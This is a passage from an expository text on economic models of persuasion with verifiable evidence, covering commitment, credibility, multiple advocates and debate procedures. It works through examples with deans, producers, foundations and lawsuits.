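Suppose the judge accepts some statements with probability 0.3, some with probability 0.7, and every other statement either always or never. Some advocates have a best chance of acceptance of 0.3. If at least half of them are deserving, the judge can raise 0.3 to 0.7 without making more mistakes. If at least half are undeserving, he can lower it to 0 without making more mistakes. Nobody else's chances change, because advocates with a better statement already use it, and those whose chance is 0 can't make the statements affected. Either change eliminates the probability 0.3 from the rule, and the judge can eliminate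 0.7 in the same way.

In the 2004 model, the judge chooses at random which part of a claim to check. This makes lying risky, unlike a random verdict, which involves no checking. If the judge couldn't choose at random what to check, the advocate would know in advance what he had to show, and the model would become a special case of the 2006 one.

### Why the best rule is credible

The paper's main result is that every optimal rule is ex post optimal when there are finitely many types. This is not obvious, because whether the judge is willing to follow the rule depends on how advocates choose among statements that serve them equally well.

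In an example from the paper, a television producer wants a guest with strong views, either hawkish or dovish. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% are pretenders who can talk like either, and 30% are ignorant and can only stay silent. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who speaks like a hawk or a dove. Her only mistake is then to invite the pretenders, so her error is 30%.

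If all the pretenders talked like doves, however, a candidate who sounded like a dove would more likely be a pretender than a dove, and the producer would want to turn him down. If the pretenders divide evenly between the two sides, a candidate who sounds like a dove is a real dove with probability 4/7, and she is happy to invite him. Any split works as long as no more than two thirds of the pretenders choose the same side, although Glazer and Rubinstein call the even split a knife-edge condition.

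The general proof shows that undeserving advocates can always spread themselves out in this way. Glazer and Rubinstein picture the statements as bridges across a river and the advocates as people who want to cross, each of whom can use only certain bridges. The judge can't tell deserving people from undeserving ones on a bridge. He chooses which bridges to open so that the number of deserving people who cross, minus the number of undeserving people who cross, is as large as possible.

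His policy is credible if people can divide themselves among equally good bridges so that each open bridge carries at least as many deserving as undeserving people, and no closed bridge attracts more deserving than undeserving people. Suppose he has found the best policy, but one open bridge carries too many undeserving people. There are two possibilities:

- Some of them can move to another open bridge that carries a surplus of deserving people, perhaps through a chain in which one group makes room for another. Moving them reduces the imbalance without changing who crosses.
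- No such move exists. The judge can then close the overcrowded bridge along with any others its undeserving users could switch to. This keeps out more undeserving than deserving people, so his original policy wasn't the best one.

The second possibility contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal, so moves of the first kind can remove every such imbalance. A similar argument applies to a closed bridge that attracts too many deserving people.

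Glazer and Rubinstein note that problems in which one party commits to its future moves don't usually have this property, and that they know of no general principle that explains why this one does.

### More than two decisions

*Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) shows that the key assumption behind the result is that the judge's payoff is a concave function of the advocate's payoff. The judge can have more than two decisions, even though the bridges in the example are either open or closed.

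Let $v(d)$ be the advocate's utility from decision $d$. The judge's payoff from the same decision, when he faces type $t$, must take the form

$$u_t(d) = c_t(v(d)),$$

where each function $c_t$ is concave. As decisions become better for the advocate, each further unit of his utility must add less to the judge's payoff than the one before, or subtract more from it. With only two decisions this is always true, because a straight line joins any two points and a straight line counts as concave.

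A judge who minimises squared error also satisfies the concavity condition if the advocate's utility is his award. This covers the audition with time for one piece, where commitment did no better than the best equilibrium. Sher's concavity assumption is stronger than the single-peakedness that Hart and colleagues assume, but it means he does not need to assume normality.

Under concavity, the judge gains nothing from random decisions, for the same reason that the dean gained nothing from random salaries. A sure award that the advocate values as much as a random one is at least as good for the judge.

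Concavity of the judge's payoff removes the gain from commitment. Suppose that under the best rule the judge sees some evidence and wishes he could give a much lower award than he promised. If his payoff is concave, he would also prefer a slightly lower award. He could have put that slightly lower award into the rule with little effect on what advocates show, since those who could get a strictly higher award with other evidence weren't showing this evidence anyway. Some of the others may switch to different evidence that earns the same award, and an argument like the one about bridges covers them. So if the judge wants to lower the award, the rule wasn't the best one. The same reasoning applies if he wants to raise it.

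When the payoff isn't concave, a small change may hurt the judge even though a large one would help him. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with three decisions, retold here with grants. A foundation can award a large grant, a small grant or nothing, and every applicant prefers them in that order. The large grant is right for 40% of applicants, who can't prove anything. The small grant is right for the other 60%, who can prove it or stay silent. The foundation gains 1 from the right grant, loses 1 from the wrong grant and gets 0 if it awards nothing.

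Under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, the foundation commits to giving a small grant to applicants who show proof and nothing to those who don't. Applicants with proof then show it, and the foundation's average payoff is 0.6. But this means that any applicant who shows nothing should get the large grant, and a foundation that hadn't committed would give it to him. Applicants with proof would foresee this and hide their proof. In every equilibrium without commitment, enough of them do so that the foundation averages only 0.2, the same as if it gave everyone a small grant.

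For applicants who should have the large grant, the foundation's payoff is 0 with no grant, −1 with a small one and 1 with a large one. It falls and then rises, so it isn't concave. Normality holds here, since every applicant can show all the proof he has, so the gain from commitment comes entirely from preferences.

Random awards help in this example too. Suppose applicants are indifferent between a small grant and an even chance of a large grant or nothing. The foundation can then offer silent applicants that even chance. Those with proof still have no reason to hide it, and the foundation's average payoff rises to 0.8.

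Commitment and randomisation are also linked when the advocate, rather than the judge, might commit, as in *Bayesian Persuasion*. For settings with finitely many states and decisions, *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that the advocate gains from being able to commit if his favourite equilibrium without commitment must involve randomisation.

### Questions and answers

Judges and interviewers usually ask questions after they hear an opening claim. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher 2014) extends Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 accept-or-reject model to any finite set of types and any evidence. The advocate claims to be a certain type. The judge then either rejects him or asks for a particular piece of evidence, which the judge may choose at random, and accepts if the advocate produces it.

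Sher shows that this short exchange is as good as any longer conversation in which the advocate can present the same total amount of evidence. If there is time for three documents, the judge can treat each set of up to three as a single piece of evidence and ask for one of these sets.

The exchange can reduce the judge's mistakes, but only if his questions are unpredictable. If an advocate knows what the judge will ask for, he can present it at the start, and the exchange adds nothing. Sher illustrates the gain with an example that has three aspects, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An advocate deserves acceptance if the number of 1s is even, and he can show only one aspect.

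If the judge can't ask questions, no rule does better than accepting anyone who shows a 0. This rule rejects only the advocate with three 1s. Three of the eight types are accepted without deserving it, so the error is 3/8. If the judge can ask questions, the advocate claims values for all three aspects, and the judge asks to see one of them at random. An undeserving advocate has to misstate at least one aspect, so the judge accepts him with probability at most 2/3. Half of all types are undeserving, so the error is at most 1/3.

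The L-principle is too weak to find this answer. In this example, accepting every deserving type and half of the undeserving ones would satisfy all its inequalities and give an error of 1/4, but no rule can achieve that. Each deserving type has three undeserving neighbours who differ from him in one aspect, and each neighbour can answer two of the three possible questions. The inequalities don't capture how much these answers overlap. Sher shows that when an advocate can reveal $k$ aspects out of $n$, the L-principle is guaranteed to give the right answer only if $k$ is $n-1$, such as one aspect out of two.

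Sher extends the 2004 credibility result to all problems of this kind by replacing the L-principle with a larger set of constraints. In some equilibrium without commitment, the probability of a mistake for each type is the same as under the judge's best questioning rule. As in the two-witness case, deserving advocates tell the truth and undeserving ones randomise among lies, which keeps the judge willing to randomise his questions.

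Sher identifies a condition, called foresight, under which questioning has no advantage. Every deserving type must have one piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that any undeserving type who could produce it could also produce everything else the deserving type has. Normality is stricter, since it requires every type, deserving or not, to have a most informative piece of evidence. Under foresight, an advocate can predict which evidence the judge will want to support his claim and can bring it without being asked, so the judge does not need to ask questions or toss a coin. His best rule is also much easier to compute, because the problem reduces to finding the largest flow through a network, for which fast methods exist.

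## What happens when several parties each present evidence about themselves?

So far the judge has faced one advocate, but many judges face several, each with evidence about his own case. A dean may have one new post to give to a department, or a government may have one hospital to place in a city. Every department wants the post, and each knows more than the dean about whom it would hire.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove in their 2019 paper that in a broad class of problems with several advocates, the judge still gains nothing from commitment. In 2023 Lipman described this as the only result he knew of on commitment with several advocates. Commitment might have a use here that it lacks with one advocate, because the judge can make what one advocate gets depend on what the others show, which gives him many more rules to choose from. Each advocate's best choice of what to show may also depend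 on what rivals show.

### One post and two departments

Suppose the economics and history departments both want the dean's new post. Giving it to economics is worth 2, 6 or 10 to the dean, and giving it to history is worth 1, 4 or 7. The three values are equally likely for each department, and the two departments' values are independent. Each department knows its own value and has a 50% chance of being able to prove it exactly. Otherwise it can prove nothing, so this is Dye evidence.

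Without commitment, the dean gives the post to whichever department he expects to be worth more. Each department therefore wants him to think as highly of it as possible, like the professor who was negotiating his salary, and it discloses by the same kind of cutoff. If economics is silent, it either has no evidence (probability 1/2, average value 6) or is hiding proof that it is worth 2 (probability 1/6). Its cutoff is the average over these cases:

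$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 6 + \tfrac16 \times 2}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac16} = 5.$$

The same calculation for history gives 3.25. Each department hides proof of its lowest value and shows proof of either of the other two. The dean then decides as follows, with his estimates in brackets.

| | History silent (3.25) | History proves 4 | History proves 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics silent (5) | Economics | Economics | History |
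| Economics proves 6 | Economics | Economics | History |
| Economics proves 10 | Economics | Economics | Economics |

Economics loses only if history proves 7 and economics does not prove 10, which happens about 14% of the time.

If the dean always chose economics, he would get 6 on average. Switching to history when it proves 7 gains him 2 if economics is silent and 1 if economics proves 6. That adds 0.25 to his average payoff.

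| What the dean knows | His expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing about either department | 6 |
| What the departments choose to show | 6.25 |
| Everything the departments could show | 6.47 |
| Both values | 6.89 |

To get from 6.25 to 6.47, the dean would need to see the evidence that the departments hide. Rewards and threats fail for the same reasons as with the professor. Economics will show proof that it is worth just 2 only if the dean promises it at least the 5/6 chance of the post that it gets by staying silent. He can then give the post to history at most one time in six. He does best to give it to history when history proves 7, and he already does that without seeing economics' proof.

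If he instead punished a silent economics department by letting history win with a 4 as well as with a 7, his payoff would fall to about 6.14.

### The favoured advocate

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that with Dye evidence and one good to allocate, some rule of this kind is optimal for the judge. The favoured advocate is the one with the highest cutoff. Unless a rival proves a value above that cutoff, the favoured advocate gets the good without having to show anything. Otherwise, the good goes to whoever proves the highest value, who may still be the favoured advocate.

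The favoured advocate can be worth less on average than another advocate. If economics could prove its value 90% of the time instead of half, its silence would be a stronger sign of a low value, and its cutoff would fall to 3. History, with a cutoff of 3.25, would become the favoured department although it is worth 2 less on average. Economics would then have to prove a value of 6 or 10 to get the post.

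The rule extends to several identical posts, which the dean gives to the departments with the highest estimates. It also covers an unpleasant task that one of several people must do, such as chairing a department. Each exemption from the task is treated as a good, and there is one fewer exemption than there are people.

### What the advocates and the judge want

The general model allows any finite list of decisions, and the judge may choose among them at random. For each advocate $i$ there is a scale $u_i(a)$ that gives each decision $a$ a number. In the dean's problem, a department's scale is 1 if it gets the post and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's payoff is

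$$v(a,t) = u_0(a) + \sum_i u_i(a)\,v_i(t_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is advocate $i$'s type and $v_i(t_i)$ is the weight the judge puts on that advocate's scale. For the dean, the weight is the value of giving the department the post. A weight can be negative, in which case the judge prefers decisions that are low on that scale. The term $u_0(a)$ covers anything about the decision that matters to the judge regardless of the types.

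This form also covers a judge who minimises squared error. If he awards $a$ to an advocate worth $\beta$, his payoff is

$$-(a-\beta)^2 = -a^2 + 2a\beta - \beta^2.$$

The judge's decision can't affect the last term, so he can ignore it. In the remaining terms, $u_0(a) = -a^2$, the scale is $a$ and the weight is $2\beta$.

The theorem assumes simple type dependence, which means that any two types of an advocate have either the same preferences or opposite ones. A positive type's utility is $u_i(a)$ and a negative type's is $-u_i(a)$. Earlier results on commitment with evidence assumed that all types of an advocate have the same preferences.

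A public project shows why negative types are useful. A town is considering a hospital whose cost its residents would share equally. Residents who value the hospital at more than their share want it, and the others don't. The town wants to build it if the residents' net benefits add up to more than zero. Suppose each resident's net benefit is 3, 1, −1 or −3 with equal probability, and he can prove it half the time.

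In the best equilibrium, residents say whether they are for or against the hospital, and the town believes them. Supporters have no reason to pose as opponents, or opponents as supporters. But both want to exaggerate, so a supporter with proof of a 1 hides it and one with proof of a 3 shows it. The town counts a supporter who shows no proof as

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac14} = \tfrac53,$$

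and an opponent who shows no proof as −5/3. If there were just two residents, a supporter who proved a 3 would outweigh an opponent who proved nothing.

Such claims are not always believable. Suppose a manager is assigning a task that some employees want and others would rather avoid, and those who want it tend to be worse at it. If the manager believed what employees said, saying they wanted the task would count against them. Those who wanted it would therefore say they didn't, and the manager would learn nothing from what employees said. The manager then couldn't distinguish between employees who show no proof, whether or not they want the task.

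### Why the shared scale matters

In most mechanism design, the designer separates types by their preferences. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy with a large deductible that only careful drivers choose. The insurer then knows that a driver who chose it is careful, and both might prefer to switch to a policy with fuller cover. But the insurer must commit in advance not to offer that switch, or careless drivers would choose the cheap policy too.

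A judge can't use tastes this way when all types share a scale, because if one type is indifferent between two decisions, every type is. If two types want opposite things, the judge can often give each what it prefers without commitment. Otherwise only evidence can separate them, and a judge can use evidence whether or not he is committed.

Commitment can be valuable even when all of an advocate's types rank the decisions in the same order. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives an example in which the judge has the same kind of payoff and the advocate has two types that rank three decisions identically. Commitment is valuable there because the types differ in how much they like the middle decision, and so in which gambles they would accept.

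### The theorem

Besides simple type dependence and this form of payoff for the judge, Ben-Porath and colleagues assume normality, finitely many types and types that are independent across advocates. Their Theorem 1 says that some best committed rule has these properties:

- The judge never randomises.
- Each advocate does best to report his type truthfully and show all his evidence, whatever the other advocates say and show.
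- Some equilibrium without commitment leads to the same decision as this rule for every combination of types.

Ben-Porath and colleagues call a rule with the second property robust. Economists usually require only that honesty be best on average for an advocate who expects the others to be honest. Here the judge does as well with a robust rule as with any rule that meets this weaker requirement, even though he has fewer robust rules to choose from. He therefore doesn't need to know what the advocates believe about one another, which would be hard to find out.

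Robustness is also stronger than two similar standard requirements. One is that an advocate should want to be honest even if he knows the others' types, provided they are honest too. The other is that honesty should be best on average against any plan the others might follow. Ben-Porath and colleagues show the difference with an example in *Supplement to "Mechanisms with Evidence"* (2019).

Two advocates, Ann and Bob, are each of type α or β. Their evidence always proves which, but they can claim anything. The judge rewards Ann if her claim matches her proof, unless Bob claims to be α while proving β, in which case the judge rewards her only if her claim and proof don't match. Bob never does this if he is honest, and he can do it only when he is β. If he is more likely to be α than β, Ann still does best on average by being honest. The rule therefore meets both standard requirements, but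 it is not robust, because Ann would lie if she knew that Bob had falsely claimed to be α.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with an optimal rule for a judge who can commit, then constructs an equilibrium without commitment in which the judge does just as well. It is easiest to follow when there is one good to allocate and every advocate wants it.

The judge can limit himself to rules under which advocates report their types truthfully and show all their evidence. Under such a rule, each type has some chance of getting the good, averaged over the other advocates' possible types. Ben-Porath and colleagues group each advocate's types by this chance. In the dean's problem, the economics department always gets the post if it can prove a 10 and gets it with probability 5/6 otherwise, so its types form two groups. A type that can pass for another must have at least as good a chance as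 the other type.

The rule may still treat two types in the same group differently. One might win against strong rivals and the other against weak ones, but equally often. The judge can replace both treatments with a mixture of the two, weighted by how likely each type is. The advocate's chance of winning stays the same. His rivals don't know his type, and it is independent of theirs, so their chances stay the same too. The judge's expected payoff is

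$$\sum_i E\big[\,\hat p_i(t_i)\,v_i(t_i)\,\big],$$

where $\hat p_i(t_i)$ is type $t_i$'s chance of getting the good. These chances haven't changed, so his payoff hasn't either. To carry out the averaged rule, he needs to know only which group each advocate belongs to.

Ben-Porath and colleagues say that this averaging is the key to their results and that it fails for more general preferences. It works under simple type dependence because two reports that are equally good for one type are equally good for all, so replacing the two treatments with their average doesn't give any type a new reason to lie.

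The next step sets up a separate disclosure game between the judge and each advocate. In this game the judge allocates nothing and only estimates the advocate's value. He wants a small squared error, while the advocate wants a high estimate. At first, each type may show only evidence that is the complete evidence of some type in its own group. The evidence an advocate shows therefore reveals his group, so after all these games the judge knows enough to carry out the best committed rule.

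The dean may also learn more than which group a department falls in. When economics proves a 6, he learns that it is worth more than its group's average. This doesn't affect his decision, because 5 and 6 both beat 4 and both lose to 7.

Such extra information never helps. To see why, suppose it did. The judge could then commit to a new rule that almost always follows the best rule but, with a tiny probability, uses the estimates from the disclosure games. If that probability is small enough, types that strictly preferred to be honest still do. A type that was indifferent between being honest and passing for another type is in the same group as that other type. It could have shown the other type's evidence in the disclosure game, so its own estimate must be at least as high, and it wins at least as often when the judge uses the estimates. Everyone would therefore still be honest, and the new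 rule would be better than the best rule, which is impossible.

So the best rule already gives the good to an advocate with the highest estimate. This lets Ben-Porath and colleagues drop the restriction on what advocates may show. If a type can pass for a type in another group, it must have the higher chance of winning. Its estimate is then at least as high too, so it gains nothing by pretending. If an advocate shows evidence that nobody was expected to show, the judge assumes that he is the least valuable type that could have it.

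Finally, Ben-Porath and colleagues combine the separate games. Each advocate shows what he would show in his own disclosure game, and the judge gives the good to the advocate with the highest estimate. A higher estimate never lowers an advocate's chance of getting the good, so his plan is best whatever the others do. The judge does at least as well as under the best committed rule, because he knows enough to follow that rule and is free to do something better. He can't do better than that rule, because he could have committed to behaving as he does in this equilibrium.

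That last point also implies the rest of the theorem. A judge who commits to his equilibrium behaviour has a best rule that is robust and doesn't randomise.

### The same decisions from different evidence

The theorem says that decisions are the same with and without commitment. It does not say that advocates show the same evidence, or that the judge responds to evidence in the same way. In the dean's problem, a rule that makes economics honest works like this:

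| What economics can prove | What it shows under the honest rule | How the dean treats it | What it shows without commitment | What the dean estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proof of 2 | As if worth 5 | Nothing | 5 |
| 6 | Proof of 6 | As if worth 6 | Proof of 6 | 6 |
| 10 | Proof of 10 | As if worth 10 | Proof of 10 | 10 |
| Nothing | Nothing | As if worth 5 | Nothing | 5 |

Under the honest rule, the dean sees proof that economics is worth 2 and has promised to disregard it. Without the promise, he would give history the post as soon as he saw the proof, because even a silent history department is worth 3.25 on average. Economics would foresee this and withhold the proof. The dean therefore sees more evidence with commitment, but in every case the post goes to the department that would have received it without commitment.

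### Who should speak first?

Courts and committees often hear parties one after another, and later speakers know what earlier ones have shown. In the equilibrium that Ben-Porath and colleagues construct, advocates still have no reason to adapt their evidence to their rivals'. The same plans remain an equilibrium whether everyone presents at once or speaks publicly in any order.

Suppose history speaks first and proves a 7. Economics now needs a 10 to win. If it can prove only a 6, it will lose whether or not it shows the proof. If history says nothing, economics will win even if it is also silent, so showing a 10 is unnecessary but harmless. Economics gains nothing in either case by departing from the plan it would have followed without hearing history. Neither department would gain from learning the other's value or evidence.

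Lipman points out that this robustness concerns only the other advocates. Each advocate still has to be right about how the judge will respond. A department that expected the dean to overlook its silence might hide a 6 and have it counted as a 5.

### When an advocate's best evidence depends on his rivals

Robustness needs each advocate to know which way he wants to push the judge's estimate of him, whatever the others do. The supplement drops three of the assumptions behind this, one at a time. (Its other examples, in which commitment itself becomes valuable, change the preferences in different ways.)

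One assumption is that an advocate's utility depends only on the decision and his own type. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob compete for a good that Bob always wants, but Ann wants only if Bob is weak. If Ann is able, she can prove it, and if Bob is strong, he can prove that. The judge wants to give the good to Ann if she is able and Bob is weak, and to Bob otherwise. In equilibrium everyone with proof shows it and the judge always makes the ideal decision, so commitment can't improve on it. But suppose Bob is strong and hides his proof. The judge will take him for weak and give the good to Ann if she proves her ability. If Ann knew that Bob was strong and hiding his proof, she would hide hers too.

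Another assumption is that the judge's weight on one advocate doesn't depend on another's type. Suppose a judge can approve no project, a small one or a large one. Ann's utility from these is 0, 1 and 3, and Bob's is 0, 1 and 4. Each is of type α or β with equal probability. Bob can't avoid proving his type, while Ann can prove hers only if she is β. The judge always gives Ann's utility a weight of 1, but his weight on Bob's depends on both types:

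| Ann's type | Bob's type | Weight on Bob | Judge's best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | α or β | −3/4 | Small project |
| β | α | −2 | No project |
| β | β | 1 | Large project |

(The supplement prints other weights for the first row, but they don't lead to the decisions it describes. A weight of −3/4 does.)

If Ann is β and proves it, she has an even chance of a large project or none, which is worth 1.5 to her on average. If she hides the proof, she gets a small project, worth 1. So she shows it, and the judge again makes the ideal decision in every case without commitment. But if Ann knew that Bob was α, she would hide the proof, because she would lose the small project by showing it. The order of speaking now matters, and the judge would not want Bob to go first.

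The remaining assumption is that advocates' types are independent. Suppose Ann is worth 1, 3 or 5 to the judge and can prove her value only if it is 3. Bob is worth 2 or 4 and always reveals which. Their values are correlated, with the following probabilities (the supplement leaves the numbers general):

| | Bob worth 2 | Bob worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann worth 1 | 69% | 1% |
| Ann worth 3 | 3% | 1% |
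| Ann worth 5 | 3% | 23% |

If Ann is silent, the judge uses Bob's value to guess hers. When Bob is worth 2, she is almost certainly worth 1, so Bob gets the good. When Bob is worth 4, she is almost certainly worth 5, so she gets it. If Ann proves that she is worth 3, she gets the good when Bob is worth 2 but not when he is worth 4. When she is worth 3, Bob is worth 2 three times out of four, so her best choice is to show the proof. But if she knew that Bob was worth 4, she would hide it and let the judge infer that she is worth 5.

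The judge gains from commitment in this example if he can commit to a lottery. Ben-Porath and colleagues say that commitment is unnecessary here too, because the judge has no effective way to tell an Ann worth 1 from an Ann worth 5, but this is true only if he can't randomise. The two types of Ann have different expectations about Bob's worth, and a lottery can use that difference to separate them. Suppose the judge lets Ann say that she is worth 1 and, if she does, gives her the good with probability 1/69 when Bob is worth 2 and never when Bob is worth 4. An Ann who really is worth 1 would have the same overall chance as before, so she is willing to say so, while an Ann worth 5 would much rather stay silent. The judge's expected payoff rises from 2.73 to 2.75. He can't get this without commitment, because he would sometimes have to give the good to someone he knows is worth 1 when he could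 give it to someone worth 2.

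## What if two advocates argue opposite sides of the same question?

In a lawsuit over an accident, the plaintiff and the defendant may both know exactly what happened, and each wants the judge to decide against the other. By contrast, each department competing for the dean's post knew only its own value. Ben-Porath and colleagues' theorem on several advocates assumes that one advocate's type carries no information about another's. When two advocates know the same facts, their types are correlated, so the theorem does not apply.

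To see whether a judge gains from committing in such a dispute, it helps to start with how much he can learn without it.

### What an unbound judge can learn

Suppose the dean's university has a budget officer who holds copies of the professor's letters and wants the professor's salary to be as low as possible. The professor shows an acceptance, and the budget officer shows a rejection. If neither shows anything, there is no news, and the dean pays 60. The dean now pays every professor exactly what he is worth, so the dean's average squared error falls from 150 to 0, and committing to a rule in advance cannot reduce it further.

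The dean doesn't need to be suspicious of silence. If he treated it as uninformative and paid the average value of all professors, he would still pay 60. Any salary that is too high or too low hurts one of the two advocates, who can then prove the truth.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between advocates brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated judge who understands the issues and knows what the parties want may not need competition, as with the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's earlier paper. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated judge. For example, if a naive dean heard from the professor and a co-author who also wanted the professor to be well paid, neither would produce the rejection letter. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or remove the judge's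 need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

The budget officer and the professor can prove everything they know, but opposed advocates can often reveal the truth with much less proof. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, show that full revelation is possible in equilibrium when advocates can prove very little. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, look for ways the judge can infer the truth even if he knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that he needs surprisingly little proof if he knows that the speakers' preferences conflict.

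A judge can use so little proof by believing one side unless the other refutes it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, give an example, retold here as a lawsuit. There are five issues, and the plaintiff should win if at least three of them favour him. He names three that he claims favour him, and the defendant wins if he can prove that one of them doesn't. The plaintiff can name three truthfully if he has a majority, but otherwise he has to include a false claim, which the defendant refutes. The judge sees at most one proof and always reaches the right verdict, so he never has a reason to depart from the rule.

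### Who bears the burden of proof?

The judge learns less when either side may lack evidence. Hyun Song Shin studied this case in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994). As Glazer and Rubinstein summarise his model, one party owes the other an unknown sum, and each party may receive signals showing whether the sum is above or below various amounts. The parties can withhold signals but can't fake them. They disclose simultaneously, and the judge then sets a payment as close as he can to the sum owed. In one equilibrium, each party reports only the signals that help its own side.

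If neither party proves his case, the judge still has to decide, and the party who then loses bears the burden of proof. A law can assign this burden in advance, but a judge without such a law will also assign it, because he has to infer something from the lack of proof.

A simpler example than Shin's shows how. Suppose the defendant is equally likely to owe damages or not. If he does, the plaintiff can prove it 80% of the time. If he doesn't, he can prove that 40% of the time. When nobody proves anything, the probability that he owes damages is

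$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.6} = 25\%.$$

The judge therefore rules for the defendant. The plaintiff bears the burden of proof because he would probably have proof if his claim were good. If the two percentages were swapped, the defendant would bear the burden.

The judge is wrong in the 10% of cases where the defendant owes damages but the plaintiff can't prove it. If he committed to ruling for the plaintiff when neither side offers proof, he would be wrong in 30% of cases. The commitment would not produce any useful evidence, because each side already proves its case whenever it can and needs to.

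### A debate with five issues

Glazer and Rubinstein's main model is harder for the judge, because the advocates can't make claims without proof. Each of the five issues is equally likely to favour the plaintiff or the defendant. Both advocates know which side each issue favours, and the judge doesn't. An advocate can only prove that an issue favours him, and there is time for just two proofs. (With time for three, the judge could ask the plaintiff to prove three issues and would never be wrong.)

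In the best procedure, the plaintiff proves one issue and the defendant answers with another. The judge then applies this rule:

| Plaintiff opens with | Defendant wins if he answers with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The plaintiff wins if the defendant gives any other answer or can't answer. The plaintiff therefore wins by opening with issue 1 if issue 2 also favours him, because the defendant then can't use issue 2. By the same reasoning, the plaintiff can win if the issues favouring him include {1,2}, {2,3,5}, {3,4}, {2,4,5} or {1,4,5}.

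The judge gets three of the 32 possible combinations of issues wrong. If only issues 1 and 2 favour the plaintiff, or only 3 and 4, the plaintiff wins without a majority. If exactly 1, 3 and 5 favour him, he loses despite having a majority, because his set contains none of the five winning sets. Every other set of three or more issues contains a winning set.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for this procedure makes fewer than three mistakes. Any such rule gives the plaintiff at most five winning sets, one for each opening. A winning set with one issue causes five mistakes, since the plaintiff wins with that issue alone or with it and any one other. A winning set with two issues causes one mistake. So a rule with fewer than three mistakes can have at most two winning sets with two issues, and its other winning sets must have at least three.

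There are ten sets of exactly three issues, and the plaintiff should win with any of them. Each pair is contained in three of these sets, and a winning set of three covers only itself. Two pairs and three larger sets therefore cover at most 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 of the ten, which leaves at least one wrong loss in addition to the two wrong wins. With one pair there are at least four mistakes, and with none at least five.

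Other procedures that allow two proofs do worse. If only one advocate speaks and proves two issues, the judge makes four mistakes under the best rule, as in the five-fact example from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper. If the advocates speak simultaneously, the expected number of mistakes is at least five, because neither advocate can respond to what the other has shown.

The remaining mistakes come from allowing advocates to prove only points in their own favour. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the judge can avoid all mistakes if the plaintiff may also open by conceding an issue. For example, a plaintiff favoured by issues 1, 3 and 5 concedes issue 4. To win, the defendant must then prove that issue 1, 3 or 5 favours him, and he can't.

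### Would an unbound judge follow the rule?

Glazer and Rubinstein first treat the rule as something a designer imposes. They then ask whether a judge who was free to decide after hearing both sides would follow it, and answer that he would if the advocates behave as follows:

- The plaintiff opens with the lowest-numbered issue that is sure to win. If he has none, he opens with the lowest-numbered issue that favours him.
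- The defendant gives the lowest-numbered answer that wins under the rule. If he has none, he gives the lowest-numbered issue that favours him.

Given the rule, neither can do better, because each wins whenever he can. It remains to check the judge.

Suppose the plaintiff opens with issue 1 and the defendant answers with issue 3. The defendant would have answered with issue 2 if he could, so issues 1 and 2 must both favour the plaintiff. The judge knows nothing about issues 4 and 5, and the plaintiff has a majority if at least one of them favours him. The probability of that is 3/4, so the judge wants to rule for the plaintiff, as the rule requires.

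If the defendant answers with 2 instead, the judge has to consider why the plaintiff opened with 1. If both 3 and 4 favoured the plaintiff, he could have won by opening with 3, and if both 4 and 5 favoured him, he could have won by opening with 5. That leaves five possibilities for the other issues favouring him: none, only 3, only 4, only 5, or both 3 and 5. He has a majority only in the last case, so the probability that he deserves to win is 1/5, and the judge rules for the defendant.

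Glazer and Rubinstein work through only some of the exchanges this way. Going through all 32 combinations gives the following probabilities that the plaintiff deserves to win. P means the plaintiff wins under the rule, and D means the defendant does.

| Opening | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 20% D | 75% P | 100% P | 100% P |
| 2 | 100% P | – | 0% D | (100%) P | 0% D |
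| 3 | 67% P | 100% P | – | 0% D | (67%) P |
| 4 | 100% P | 0% D | (100%) P | – | (0%) D |
| 5 | 0% D | 100% P | (100%) P | (0%) D | – |

The plaintiff wins exactly where the probability is above 50%, so the judge is always willing to follow the rule. The three mistakes come from the entries of 20%, 75% and 67%, where the judge makes the better guess but is sometimes wrong.

The figures in brackets are for exchanges that never happen if both advocates follow their plans, so Bayes' rule doesn't settle what the judge should believe. These figures are based on the assumption that the defendant had several equally good answers and happened to choose one other than the one he planned, and that every defendant in that position was equally likely to do so. Glazer and Rubinstein discuss only one of these exchanges, an opening of 3 answered with 5. They assume the judge believes that 1, 2 and 3 all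 favour the plaintiff, which leads to the same verdict.

As with the television producer's pretenders, the rule's credibility depends on what advocates do when they are indifferent. A defendant who has issues 1, 2 and 5 deserves to win, but he has no winning answer to an opening of 3. If he always answered 3 with 5, and no other defendant ever did, the judge would recognise him and want to rule in his favour, contrary to the rule.

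The game also has worse equilibria. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, the plaintiff opens with the first issue that favours him, and the defendant answers with the next one that favours the defendant, going back to the start of the list if necessary. The judge infers that the issues each side skipped favour the other, counts the issues he now knows favour each side, and rules for the plaintiff in a tie. This judge makes seven mistakes instead of three. But the best equilibrium makes as few mistakes as the best rule, so the value of commitment is still zero for this procedure.

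### Answers that count as admissions

Under the best rule, the plaintiff wins if he opens with issue 1 and the defendant answers with issue 3, and also if he opens with 3 and the defendant answers with 1. The two issues are equally strong evidence, but the defendant loses both times because he passed over a better answer, which shows that he doesn't have it. A judge who only counted the issues proved would see one for each side and have no reason to favour either.

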